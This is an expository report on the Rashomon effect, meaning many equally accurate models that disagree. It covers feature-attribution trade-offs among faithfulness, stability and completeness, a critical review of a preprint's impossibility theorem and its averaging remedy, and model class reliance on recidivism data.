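# When Equally Accurate Models Force Trade-offs in Explanation: The Rashomon Effect and Its Necessity Conditions

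## Equally accurate models and what an explanation is asked to do

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that predict about equally well from the same data but work differently. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman (2001) introduced the term to statistics in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. The effect matters for explaining predictions because two models with the same error rate can reach the same answer for different reasons. People may then have to choose among the qualities they want from an explanation. Such choices may or may not go away when there is only one model to explain.

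### Breiman's observation

Breiman defined the effect as "a multitude of different descriptions" within a class of functions, all with about the same minimum error. His easiest example is linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five of them. There are about 140,000 five-variable subsets, and generally many have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three equations that together contain fourteen different variables, only one of which appears in more than one equation. A reader who saw only one equation would come away confident about which variables matter, even though most of those variables are absent from the other two.

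He found the same thing in other kinds of models. When he removed a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

In a more recent example, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven kinds of model to a dataset from the credit scoring company FICO to predict loan default from 23 features. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 percent. For four of the models, they then scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much the loss (the measure of prediction error) rose. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the loss rose by 18 percent when they scrambled ExternalRiskEstimate and by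 3 percent when they scrambled NetFractionRevolvingBurden. For logistic regression, the figures were 2 percent and 23 percent. The two models differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point. A pair of features that two good models rank in opposite orders, like these two, is called a *reversal*.

Modern training procedures produce such differences without anyone intending them. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, summarises a study in which he and 39 colleagues retrained neural networks for images, language and clinical risk, usually changing only the random starting weights. The retrained networks had near-identical test performance but differed much more in behaviour that the test did not measure, such as sensitivity to pixelated images. They called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the accuracy criterion do not determine some practically important behaviour,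 which often depends on the random seed instead.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the effect is so common partly because of noise. In a noisy problem, such as one involving loans, two people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models overfit, and analysts switch to simpler classes in which a larger fraction of the models look about equally good. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either shows a chair or does not. The results for image classifiers in D'Amour's study suggest that the effect still occurs in such problems.

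### The Rashomon set

"About equally well" needs a number. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from a dataset and three choices: a class of models $F$, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth; a loss; and a tolerance, here written $\varepsilon$, which is the extra loss a model may have and still count as good. Write $\hat{L}(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ on the sample and $\hat{f}$ for the model in the class with the lowest such loss. The Rashomon set is then

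$$\hat{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A made-up example with ten borrowers shows how this works.

| Borrowers | Late payments | High debt | Rents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes | default |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | default |
| 6 | no | yes | no | repaid |
| 7–9 | no | no | yes | repaid |
| 10 | no | no | no | repaid |

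Suppose the class contains three rules, each of which predicts default when one particular feature is present. The late-payment rule fails to flag borrower 5 and classifies everyone else correctly. The debt rule flags all five defaulters but also wrongly flags borrower 6. The renting rule wrongly flags borrowers 7, 8 and 9. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the three losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the Rashomon set contains the late-payment rule and the debt rule, which are equally accurate but use different features.

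Changing any of the three choices can change which rules are in the set. If $\varepsilon$ is raised to 0.2, the renting rule enters. If a missed default counts as five times as bad as a false alarm, the loss of the late-payment rule rises to 0.5 while that of the debt rule stays at 0.1, so only the debt rule remains at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Under the original loss, suppose the class also includes a rule that predicts default for people who have high debt *and* rent. That rule makes no errors on these ten people, so the best loss falls to 0, and the debt and late-payment rules both drop out at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

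Whether a dataset admits many good models or only one therefore depends on the model class, the loss and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. An analyst can often make the Rashomon effect disappear on paper by shrinking $\varepsilon$. In the FICO comparison, boosted trees were 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model, so a tolerance of one point would have excluded them.

Other definitions require more than similar loss. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and report that most studies judge models by loss alone. They propose comparing models on several measures, with a separate tolerance for each. A lender who also required equal numbers of false alarms would not treat the late-payment rule and the debt rule as equivalent, because the late-payment rule raises none and the debt rule raises one.

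A large Rashomon set produces a Rashomon effect for explanations only if its models differ in what the explanation reports. In a class with continuous coefficients, such as linear regression, any positive tolerance will usually admit infinitely many models, but many of them are nearly identical. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set, measures how plentiful good models are but not whether they work differently.

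### The sample, the distribution and the models someone found

The set above is defined on a sample of ten borrowers. The *true* Rashomon set uses the same formula, but with the expected loss under the distribution that the data come from instead of the average loss on the sample. Semenova and colleagues point out that nobody can explore the true set, because the distribution is unknown. A model can be in either set without being in the other. The rule that combines debt and renting got all ten borrowers right, perhaps by luck, and might do worse than debt alone on the next thousand. A rule that does well in general might do badly on these ten.

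Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define both versions, but they measure the tolerance from a reference model that the analyst chooses in advance. They note that measuring from the best model in the class would be attractive but is generally infeasible because that model is unknown. If the reference model is in the class, their true set always contains the set measured from the best model, so it errs towards including too many models.

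In practice there is often a third collection, the models actually found. Full enumeration is feasible for sparse decision trees and sets of rules but generally intractable, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), and *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) cites earlier work that separates the theoretical Rashomon set from the sampled one for this reason. Finding two models that order a pair of features differently shows that the full set contains a reversal, but finding a hundred that agree does not rule out a reversal among the models not yet found.

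### Attributions and SHAP values

An *attribution* is a number that measures how much a feature counts in a model or in one of its predictions. The rise in loss under scrambling is one kind. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values are another, and they are very widely used. For a single prediction, the method measures how the expected prediction changes as the features become known one at a time, and it attributes each change to the feature just revealed. Since the size of the change depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders.

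One rule predicts default (1) for people who have high debt and rent, and repayment (0) for everyone else. It predicts 1 for borrower 1. To explain this prediction, we start from the baseline, which is the expected prediction when we know nothing about the borrower. The baseline is 0.5 because the rule predicts default for five people out of ten. If we learn that borrower 1 has high debt and draw the renting value at random from the ten people, the expected prediction rises to 0.8, because eight of them rent. Debt therefore gets 0.3. Learning that borrower 1 rents raises the prediction to 1, so renting gets 0.2. If we learn about renting first, the expected prediction rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, because six people in ten have high debt. Renting then gets 0.1 and debt gets 0.4. Averaged over the two orders, debt gets 0.35 and renting gets 0.15. Late payments get 0 because the rule does not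 use them. These values add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the baseline, as the *sum-to-output property* requires.

This calculation filled in the unknown features from the whole group, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP fills them in from people who share the known features. Late payments then do get some credit, because everyone in the table with late payments also rents and has high debt. A feature's SHAP value therefore depends on which version of SHAP is used.

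Averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many predictions gives its attribution for the model as a whole, and the features can then be ranked by that average.

### Faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint, defines three properties one might want such a ranking to have. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the attribution of feature $j$ in model $f$, and let $j \succ k$ mean that the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.

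- The ranking is *faithful* to $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is one fixed ranking, the same for every model under consideration.
- It is *complete* if for every pair of features either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$, with no ties.

Faithfulness and stability also apply to explanations of other forms. A faithful explanation agrees with what the model does, and a stable one stays the same whichever model in the Rashomon set an analyst uses. Completeness, as used here, applies only to rankings. Some papers use the word for the sum-to-output property, a difference Caraker and colleagues note in a footnote.

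In the earlier example, the late-payment rule gives all the attribution to late payments and none to debt, while the debt rule does the reverse. A ranking with late payments on top is faithful to the late-payment rule but not to the debt rule. Giving each rule its own ranking restores faithfulness but loses stability. Declaring a tie is stable but incomplete, and under the strict definition it is also unfaithful to both rules, because each puts one feature above the other. This is a small version of the impossibility that Caraker and colleagues prove for correlated features.

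### What this model does, and what the data support

People want explanations to be both faithful and stable largely because they ask for explanations with two different aims, which Caraker and colleagues call model-level and population-level explanation.

Suppose a lender uses the debt rule and turns down borrower 6. If borrower 6 asks why, the correct answer is high debt. The late-payment rule would have approved the loan, which may be grounds for complaint, but that rule played no part in the lender's decision. A researcher might instead ask whether debt or late payments better predicts default. For her, the debt rule is one of several good models, and an explanation that changes with the choice of rule reflects that choice rather than which feature is the better predictor. If she considers only one-feature rules, the answer is that either feature works equally well and that data on ten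 borrowers is not enough to choose between them.

Breiman had this second aim in mind when he imagined two statisticians who each fit a satisfactory model to the same data and draw different conclusions about nature's mechanism. Rudin argues that when there are many good models, modellers cannot determine which one generated the data. Even if all good models relied on debt, it would not follow that paying off debt prevents default, because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it.

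### Trade-offs, and systems with only one model

An *explanation trade-off* is a set of desirable properties that no explanation can have all at once. A better method might fix the shortcomings of current methods, but it could not remove a trade-off. Whether a trade-off exists also depends on the form of the explanation. A sentence can easily say "either feature would do", but a ranking can't, so properties that conflict in rankings may be compatible in other kinds of explanation.

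A *fully specified system* has exactly one model to explain, so there is no choice among equally accurate models. Examples include a scoring formula already in use and a function that somebody wrote by hand. Stability requires no trade-off in such a system because there is no other model to switch to. Caraker and colleagues therefore list a deterministic model class that produces a single model as one of the few ways to avoid their impossibility result.

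We can end up with one model because the data, model class, loss and tolerance leave only one member in the Rashomon set, or because someone picks one member from a set of many and disregards the rest. Picking a model is enough to fix what needs explaining if the question is what the model does, but it doesn't show what the data support. For example, a lender who adopts the debt rule has not learned from that choice that late payments matter less.

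### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If fixing the model removes the conflict between faithfulness, stability and completeness, one might guess that it removes every explanation trade-off. That would make the Rashomon effect *necessary* for such trade-offs, which is easy to confuse with its being *sufficient* for them.

An empty tank is sufficient to stop a petrol car from starting, but it is not necessary, because a flat battery will also stop it. To prove that an empty tank was necessary, a mechanic would have to show that every car with fuel in it starts. A single fuelled car that doesn't start would refute the claim, and inspecting any number of cars with empty tanks would not help prove it.

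The same division applies to proofs about explanations. A *sufficiency result* proves that a stated condition produces a trade-off. A *necessity result* proves that the trade-off arises only under that condition, so when the condition is absent, some explanation has every wanted property. The impossibility result in Caraker and colleagues is a sufficiency result because its proof assumes models that rank features in opposite orders and derives the conflict from them. The table shows how a single case bears on each claim.

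| | Trade-off | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Many good models** | Compatible with both claims; no test of necessity | Refutes the claim that many good models are sufficient |
| **One model** | Refutes the claim that many good models are necessary | Compatible with both claims; cannot prove necessity |

The ten borrowers provide examples for three of the four cells. The late-payment rule and the debt rule together give many good models (here, two) and a trade-off. The debt rule alone gives one good model and no trade-off. If the class contains only the debt rule and the rule that combines debt with renting, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are many good models (again, two) without a trade-off. Both rules are in the set and they work differently, but the ranking debt, renting, late payments is faithful to both, stable and complete.

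The remaining cell, one model with a trade-off, is empty if these three properties are the only requirements. With a single model, sorting the features by attribution and breaking ties arbitrarily produces a ranking that is faithful, complete and trivially stable. A trade-off can arise for a single model only if the explanation must also meet other requirements, such as attributions that change smoothly from one input to the next or a summary short enough to read.

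## Two correlated features: a trade-off that cannot be avoided

Among the ten borrowers, the late-payment rule and the debt rule predicted equally well but ranked the features in opposite orders, so no ranking could be stable, complete and faithful to both rules. Caraker and colleagues prove in their preprint that any such reversal leads to the same conflict. They also argue that reversals are practically unavoidable when features are highly correlated and have similar effects. The proof is short and correct, but the accompanying formulas and experiments are less reliable, and some contradict each other.

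### The theorem and its proof

Caraker and colleagues assume that the features fall into groups whose members correlate with one another, such as several measurements of a tumour's size. A class of models has the *Rashomon property* if, for every two features $j$ and $k$ in the same group, it contains models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

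In other words, every pair within a group has a reversal. The theorem is that no ranking can then be faithful to every model, stable and complete. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two features in the same group, with one model $f$ that puts $j$ ahead and another model $f'$ that puts $k$ ahead.
2. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose it puts $j$ above $k$.
3. A stable ranking is the same for every model, so it also puts $j$ above $k$ when the model is $f'$.
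4. Faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put $k$ above $j$ in step 2, it would have contradicted $f$ instead.

One reversal is enough for this argument, so the definition is stronger than necessary. It also doesn't require the models to be accurate. A class containing one accurate model and one very inaccurate model could have the Rashomon property, but it wouldn't matter if a ranking were unfaithful to the inaccurate one. The theorem matters when both models belong to the Rashomon set.

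In the borrower example, even a tie was unfaithful to both rules under the strict definition. The same is true for any reversal, so the contradiction does not depend on completeness. Yet Caraker and colleagues say that any two of the three properties can hold together, and they recommend ties as the solution.

That advice makes sense only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave out a model's order but must not contradict it. The four steps still work under this definition, and any two of the properties are now compatible. Separate rankings for each model are faithful and complete, a tie is faithful and stable, and alphabetical order is stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues switch to the weaker definition without saying so when they measure unfaithfulness, since they don't count a tie as an error.

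### Why interchangeable features produce reversals

The theorem assumes that reversals exist, and Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show where they come from. For example, we might predict heating demand from the readings of two equally precise thermometers in the same room. Exchanging the thermometers would leave the joint distribution of readings and demand unchanged. If a model in the Rashomon set relies more on thermometer A, a copy that first swaps the two readings has the same expected loss but relies more on thermometer B. The copy is therefore also in the Rashomon set, and the two models form a reversal.

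The model class must contain the swapped copy, as it does for linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks unless someone builds in a preference for particular features. The class must also contain a good model that treats the thermometers unequally. If it contained only models that use the average of the two readings, there would be no reversal.

The original model and its copy have the same expected loss, so the argument applies directly to the true Rashomon set. On a finite sample their losses will differ slightly, so a very small $\varepsilon$ could exclude one of them.

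The set can contain a reversal even if no one trains both models, so Caraker and colleagues add an argument about training. If the training procedure is random and treats the two features alike, the two orders are equally likely. They conclude that each order occurs half the time, on the grounds that exact ties have probability zero, though they call their argument for this informal. Their own idealised account of boosted trees contradicts this conclusion. In that account, each model favours one feature in a group of $m$ and treats the others identically, so a given pair ties with probability $(m-2)/m$ and each order occurs with probability $1/m$. In a group of five, each order occurs 20 percent of the time and the pair ties 60 percent of the time. The theorem still applies, because it requires only that both orders occur.

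The procedure also needs a source of variation. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, without randomly sampling rows or features, all 50 random seeds gave identical rankings. The Rashomon set was no smaller, but the procedure returned the same member every time. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the rows, reversals came back.

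### How different two features have to be

Real features are rarely as interchangeable as the two thermometers. The preprint analyzes linear regression only when the coefficients are equal. The following calculation, which is original to this report, allows them to differ.

Let

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \text{noise},$$

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation $\rho$ is at least 0 and below 1, and the noise is independent of them. Both coefficients are positive and $\beta_1$ is larger by $\Delta$. The model class contains every equation of the form $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$, and the loss is expected squared error. We use the absolute size of a coefficient as the feature's attribution. Average absolute SHAP values give the same order if the two features have the same distribution and the method fills in unknown features regardless of the known ones.

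The best model uses the true coefficients, and its loss is the noise variance. Any other model has an extra loss of

$$(b_1-\beta_1)^2 + (b_2-\beta_2)^2 + 2\rho\,(b_1-\beta_1)(b_2-\beta_2).$$

Write $s$ for the change in the sum of the two coefficients and $t$ for the change in their difference, $b_1 - b_2$. The extra loss then becomes

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,s^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,t^2.$$

A reversal requires the difference to fall from $\Delta$ to just below zero, so $t$ has to go slightly past $-\Delta$. The sum can stay as it is, so the cheapest option has $s = 0$. A reversal therefore exists in the Rashomon set exactly when

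$$\varepsilon > \frac{\Delta^2(1-\rho)}{2}.$$

When two features are highly correlated, their importance ranking can reverse with little loss of accuracy because they carry largely the same information. Moving some weight from $X_1$ to $X_2$ hardly changes the predictions.

Suppose the coefficients are 1.1 and 0.9, the noise variance is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is one percent of the best achievable loss.

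| Correlation | Cost of the cheapest reversal | Values of $b_1 - b_2$ in the Rashomon set | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.34 | $X_1$ always ahead |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.40 | $X_1$ ahead or tied |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | −0.25 to 0.65 | Open |

With uncorrelated features, every model in the set gives $X_1$ more weight than $X_2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the set contains a model with coefficients of about 1.32 and 0.68 and another with 0.88 and 1.12. The true coefficients are the same with or without the correlation.

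Correlation alone does not determine whether the order can be reversed. If $\Delta$ is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, reversing the order raises the loss by at least 0.05, so the order is fixed at this tolerance. If $\Delta$ is 0, an arbitrarily small increase in loss is enough, so any positive tolerance allows a reversal even when the features are uncorrelated. Zero correlation therefore does not prevent a reversal in this case, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to escape their theorem.

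Their results on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 samples and 30 features, also show that correlated features swap ranks more often when their importance is similar. They retrained XGBoost 50 times and recorded how often the models ordered each pair of features differently, which they call the flip rate. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, had a flip rate of 48 percent. The rate was 2 percent for "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance.

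However, a flip rate does not directly test whether a Rashomon set contains reversals. With enough data, ordinary linear regression would recover coefficients close to 1.1 and 0.9 every time, so retraining would almost never flip the order, but at $\rho = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the Rashomon set would still contain the reversal.

Conditional SHAP accounts for correlation by filling in unknown features from cases that share the known ones, but in the linear example it ranks the features in the same order as ordinary SHAP. If the features are jointly normal, the variance of the conditional SHAP values for $X_1$ exceeds that for $X_2$ by $(1-\rho^2)(b_1^2-b_2^2)$. The feature with the larger coefficient therefore still comes first, and the threshold for a reversal is the same. Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP fails for symmetric features and suggest that it can separate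 features with unequal effects, but in this example it does so only when ordinary SHAP does too.

### Boosted trees, Lasso and random forests

A reversal shows that two models rank the features in opposite orders, but not how far apart the features' attributions are in each model. Caraker and colleagues try to predict the *attribution ratio*, which is the attribution of the leading feature in a correlated group divided by that of another feature in the group.

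Boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose two equally useful features compete and the first tree happens to split on $j$. That split uses up the information $k$ shares with $j$, which leaves $k$ with only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance to contribute. Feature $j$ keeps this head start in the later trees. From this Caraker and colleagues estimate that, over $T$ trees, $j$ gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and $k$ gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If attributions are proportional to splits, the ratio is

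$$\frac{\varphi_j}{\varphi_k} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this comes to 5.26. They measured the ratio of split counts in XGBoost and got much lower values.

| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split (stumps) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
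| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

Caraker and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that one split divides a feature into only two ranges. For a normally distributed feature, this captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 64 percent, of the variance. They replace $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$ and find that $\alpha = 0.60$ fits the stumps best. The corrected formula gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99, but only 1.06 at 0.3, where they measured 1.28. It also contradicts the preprint's headline claim that the ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, because with $\alpha = 0.60$ the ratio never exceeds 2.5.

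The experiment also did not match the derivation's assumptions very closely. The derivation assumes two competing features and a learning rate small enough that each tree corrects only a little of the remaining error, while the experiment used groups of five features and a learning rate of 1. Attributions were also not proportional to the number of splits. Across the breast cancer models, the SHAP value per split had a standard deviation of about 35 percent of its mean for stumps and 66 percent for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call the ratios order-of-magnitude predictions.

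The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which can push some of them to exactly zero. The preprint claims that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, so the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. The linear example is a counterexample. Suppose we minimise half the expected squared error plus $\lambda(|b_1| + |b_2|)$. The Lasso then subtracts $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ from both coefficients as long as both remain positive. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficients fall from 1.1 and 0.9 to about 1.05 and 0.85, a ratio of 1.24. The Lasso drops $X_2$ only when $\lambda$ reaches 1.71, and drops $X_1$ as well at 1.91. In a small sample it may pick almost arbitrarily between near-duplicates, but this does not make the ratio infinite at every positive correlation.

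Random forests train their trees independently, so no feature gains an advantage from an earlier tree. Each of $m$ interchangeable features receives about $T/m$ of the splits, and the ratio between their attributions approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues present this as a milder violation, but they report no experiments on forests or the Lasso. Someone who reads the attributions can see from a ratio close to 1 that the features count about equally, but someone who sees only the ranking cannot. A forest that gives one feature 1.01 times the attribution of another still ranks the first feature higher, and the next forest may reverse the order.

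There is no general formula for neural networks, so their flip rates have to be measured. On the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10 percent, compared with 162 for XGBoost. SHAP values for neural networks are estimates, so some flips could come from estimation error. To check this, Caraker and colleagues recomputed the values 20 times for a single network, and only 47 pairs exceeded 10 percent. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between networks. The XGBoost count is also inflated, because each model had its own test set. With a common test set, it fell to 102.

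### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). An analyst trains $M$ models independently, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and then averages those values across the models. This changes the explanation but not the model in use. Interchangeable features have equal expected averages, so in theory DASH reports a tie within each group of them and a clear order between groups.

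They compared this with an alternative that computes a confidence interval for each attribution and leaves a pair unranked if their intervals overlap. The simulated data had ten features in two groups of five.

| Method | Flips at $\rho = 0.5$ | Flips at $\rho = 0.7$ | Flips at $\rho = 0.9$ | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
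| Confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the interval method has fewer flips partly because it skips the hardest pairs. They describe the experiment as having 20 pairs, which is all that two groups of five contain, but they count 40 in the results without explaining why.

A bigger problem is that DASH ranked every pair, although in theory it should have reported ties. Two averages over 25 models are almost never exactly equal, so sorting them produces a complete ranking. But if two features are interchangeable, the averaged difference is equally likely to favour either one. Averaging makes the difference smaller without making its sign more reliable, so a second batch of 25 models would reverse the order about half the time.

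The fall from 18.7 to 3.7 percent therefore probably came from pairs with a small but consistent difference, which averaging made easier to detect. The single-model rate also supports this explanation, because interchangeable features should flip about half the time once ties are broken, as they did in another of the paper's simulations at the same correlation. The comparison is good evidence that averaging can recover small differences between features, but not that DASH reports ties where it should.

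An analyst needs an extra rule to report ties. Under the preprint's rule, the analyst divides each pair's average difference in attribution by its standard error to get $Z$, and reports a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96. Caraker and colleagues say that above this cutoff the flip rate is at most about 2.5 percent, apart from a correction for the limited number of models. That is roughly right for a new average over the same number of models, but far too low for individual models. Their own formula for the individual flip rate is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $M$ is the number of models. With $M = 25$ and $Z = 1.96$, this comes to 35 percent, so about a third of the individual models can put the features in the other order even when the pair is not reported as a tie.

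Their breast cancer results raise a similar doubt. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 44.8 percent with one model, 45.2 percent when averaging over 10, 29.8 percent over 25 and zero over 50. But they had trained only 50 models. If they drew the models without repetition, there was only one possible group of 50, so the flip rate at 50 had to be zero. Their formula for the required number of models gives about 120 for this pair.

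Good models can disagree even when their average is perfectly reproducible. In the linear example with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Rashomon set is an ellipse centred on the true coefficients, so an even average over it ranks $X_1$ above $X_2$. Yet models that rank $X_2$ higher cover more than a fifth of the ellipse's area. The average can be a sensible answer to which feature usually matters more, but it could be the wrong answer for someone who wants to know why a particular model turned them down. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

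They also claim that every method belongs to one of exactly two families. Methods in one family follow a single model and are faithful to it and complete, but unstable. Methods in the other average over many models and are stable, but leave ties. However, a method could use averages to order the groups and then list the features within each group by their column order in the dataset. This method would belong to neither family. It would be stable and complete, but for interchangeable features it would contradict about half the models. Few people would want to use it, but "pick two" allows it as a way of giving up faithfulness.

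The proof of the two-family claim also excludes outputs other than fixed rankings, such as a statement that 60 percent of good models put debt first. Such a statement might be the most informative thing to tell a researcher. The claim is more useful as a description of two reasonable options than as a complete list.

### Conflicting tables and machine-checked proofs

Caraker and colleagues also ran simulations to find out how large a difference in effect makes rankings reliable, but two of their tables conflict. In a sweep over six correlations, the rankings of features with a correlation of 0.9 and an effect gap of 0.2 flip 48 percent of the time. The rate falls to 40 percent at a gap of 0.5 and reaches zero only at 1.0. In a finer sweep at the same correlation, the rate is 48 percent at a gap of 0.1 and zero at 0.2. They conclude from the finer sweep that the transition is sharp, and they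 do not mention the gradual decline in the other table.

Different sample sizes or training settings might explain the discrepancy, but the preprint does not give enough detail to tell. The linear calculation cannot settle it, since boosted trees are not linear models. In that calculation, the gap needed to rule out a reversal at a fixed tolerance is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)}$, which grows by a factor of about 2.2 between correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. In the broad sweep, the gap needed for reliable rankings grows about sixfold, while the finer sweep implies hardly any growth. Both tables support the claim that larger gaps mean fewer flips, but neither provides a cutoff that an analyst should rely on.

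The preprint reports 305 theorems verified in Lean 4, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from stated assumptions. This check is more reassuring for some theorems than for others. The impossibility theorem assumes only that reversals exist, so the check covers everything that matters. The proof of the boosted-tree ratio takes the formulas for the number of splits as axioms. Lean confirms that dividing one formula by the other gives $1/(1-\rho^2)$, but it cannot check whether XGBoost produces those numbers of splits. The measured ratio of 1.99 suggests that XGBoost does not.

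Formal checking caught mistakes. An early version of the axioms implied that any collection of models favours each feature in a group equally often, which cannot be true if all the models are identical. Caraker and colleagues replaced this with an explicit condition. They also report that AI agents wrote the code for most of the theorems in a single session. The proofs are no less valid for this, because Lean checks every proof the same way, but readers still have to confirm that each formal statement means what the accompanying text claims.

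Lean does not check the preprint's prose, which misstates an earlier result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich model classes, including neural networks, methods that satisfy both linearity and completeness (here meaning the sum-to-output property) can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The preprint describes this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP values have both.

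### Whether the definitions build in the conflict

A sceptic could object that the theorem is true almost by definition: if two models disagree, of course no single ranking can match both.

Caraker and colleagues largely concede this. In an appendix they compare their theorem with Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining voters' rankings into one. Arrow allows the collective ranking to depend on all the votes and still finds that a few reasonable conditions conflict. In their own theorem the ranking may not depend on the model, and they write that "a constant ranking cannot agree with conflicting instances". They call a common generalisation of the two theorems "a one-line observation" and see the real content as the size of the attribution ratio, the averaging remedy and the geometry of the Rashomon set.

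Of these results, the geometric ones hold up best. The symmetry argument identifies conditions under which good models must disagree, and the linear threshold extends it to features that are not quite interchangeable. Neither result follows from the definitions of faithfulness and stability. By contrast, the predicted attribution ratio for boosted trees is far from the measured values, and the averaging experiments do not show the ties that the theory predicts.

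People implicitly demand a single ranking that suits every model whenever they publish one model's ranking as a finding about the data. Caraker and colleagues looked at four pairs of breast cancer features that published studies had ranked as though the order were stable. In their 50 retrained models, the flip rates for these pairs ranged from 28 to 48 percent. Another research team with an equally good model could easily have reported the opposite order, even if the published rankings were faithful to the models behind them.

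## Recidivism prediction: how far good models disagree about a variable

A large Rashomon set forces a choice only if it contains a reversal, so an analyst has to know how much the good models differ in their use of each variable. Fisher and colleagues proposed *model class reliance* to measure this and applied it to criminal records from Broward County, Florida.

### From one model to the whole set

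The calculation starts with a single model $f$ and a variable $j$. We scramble the variable by giving each person someone else's value for it, while leaving the outcome and the other variables alone. *Model reliance* is the ratio of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with variable } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles without the variable's information. Fisher and colleagues average over all possible swaps between two people instead of one random shuffle.

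The debt rule has a loss of 0.1 on the ten borrowers. If we give each borrower the debt value of each of the other nine in turn, the rule gets 49 of the 90 combinations wrong. Its loss rises to 0.54, so its reliance on debt is 5.4. Its reliance on late payments is 1 because it never uses them. The late-payment rule has a reliance of 5.4 on late payments and 1 on debt.

Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest ratio in the Rashomon set:

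$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Big]$$

With only those two rules in the set, the range is 1 to 5.4 for both debt and late payments. If the lower end of a range is high, every good model relies heavily on the variable. If the upper end is low, no good model relies on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

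Many analysts instead retrain a model without the variable and see how much worse it gets. That measures whether other variables can replace it. If we removed debt from the borrower data, the late-payment rule would predict just as well as the debt rule did, even though the debt rule relies entirely on debt.

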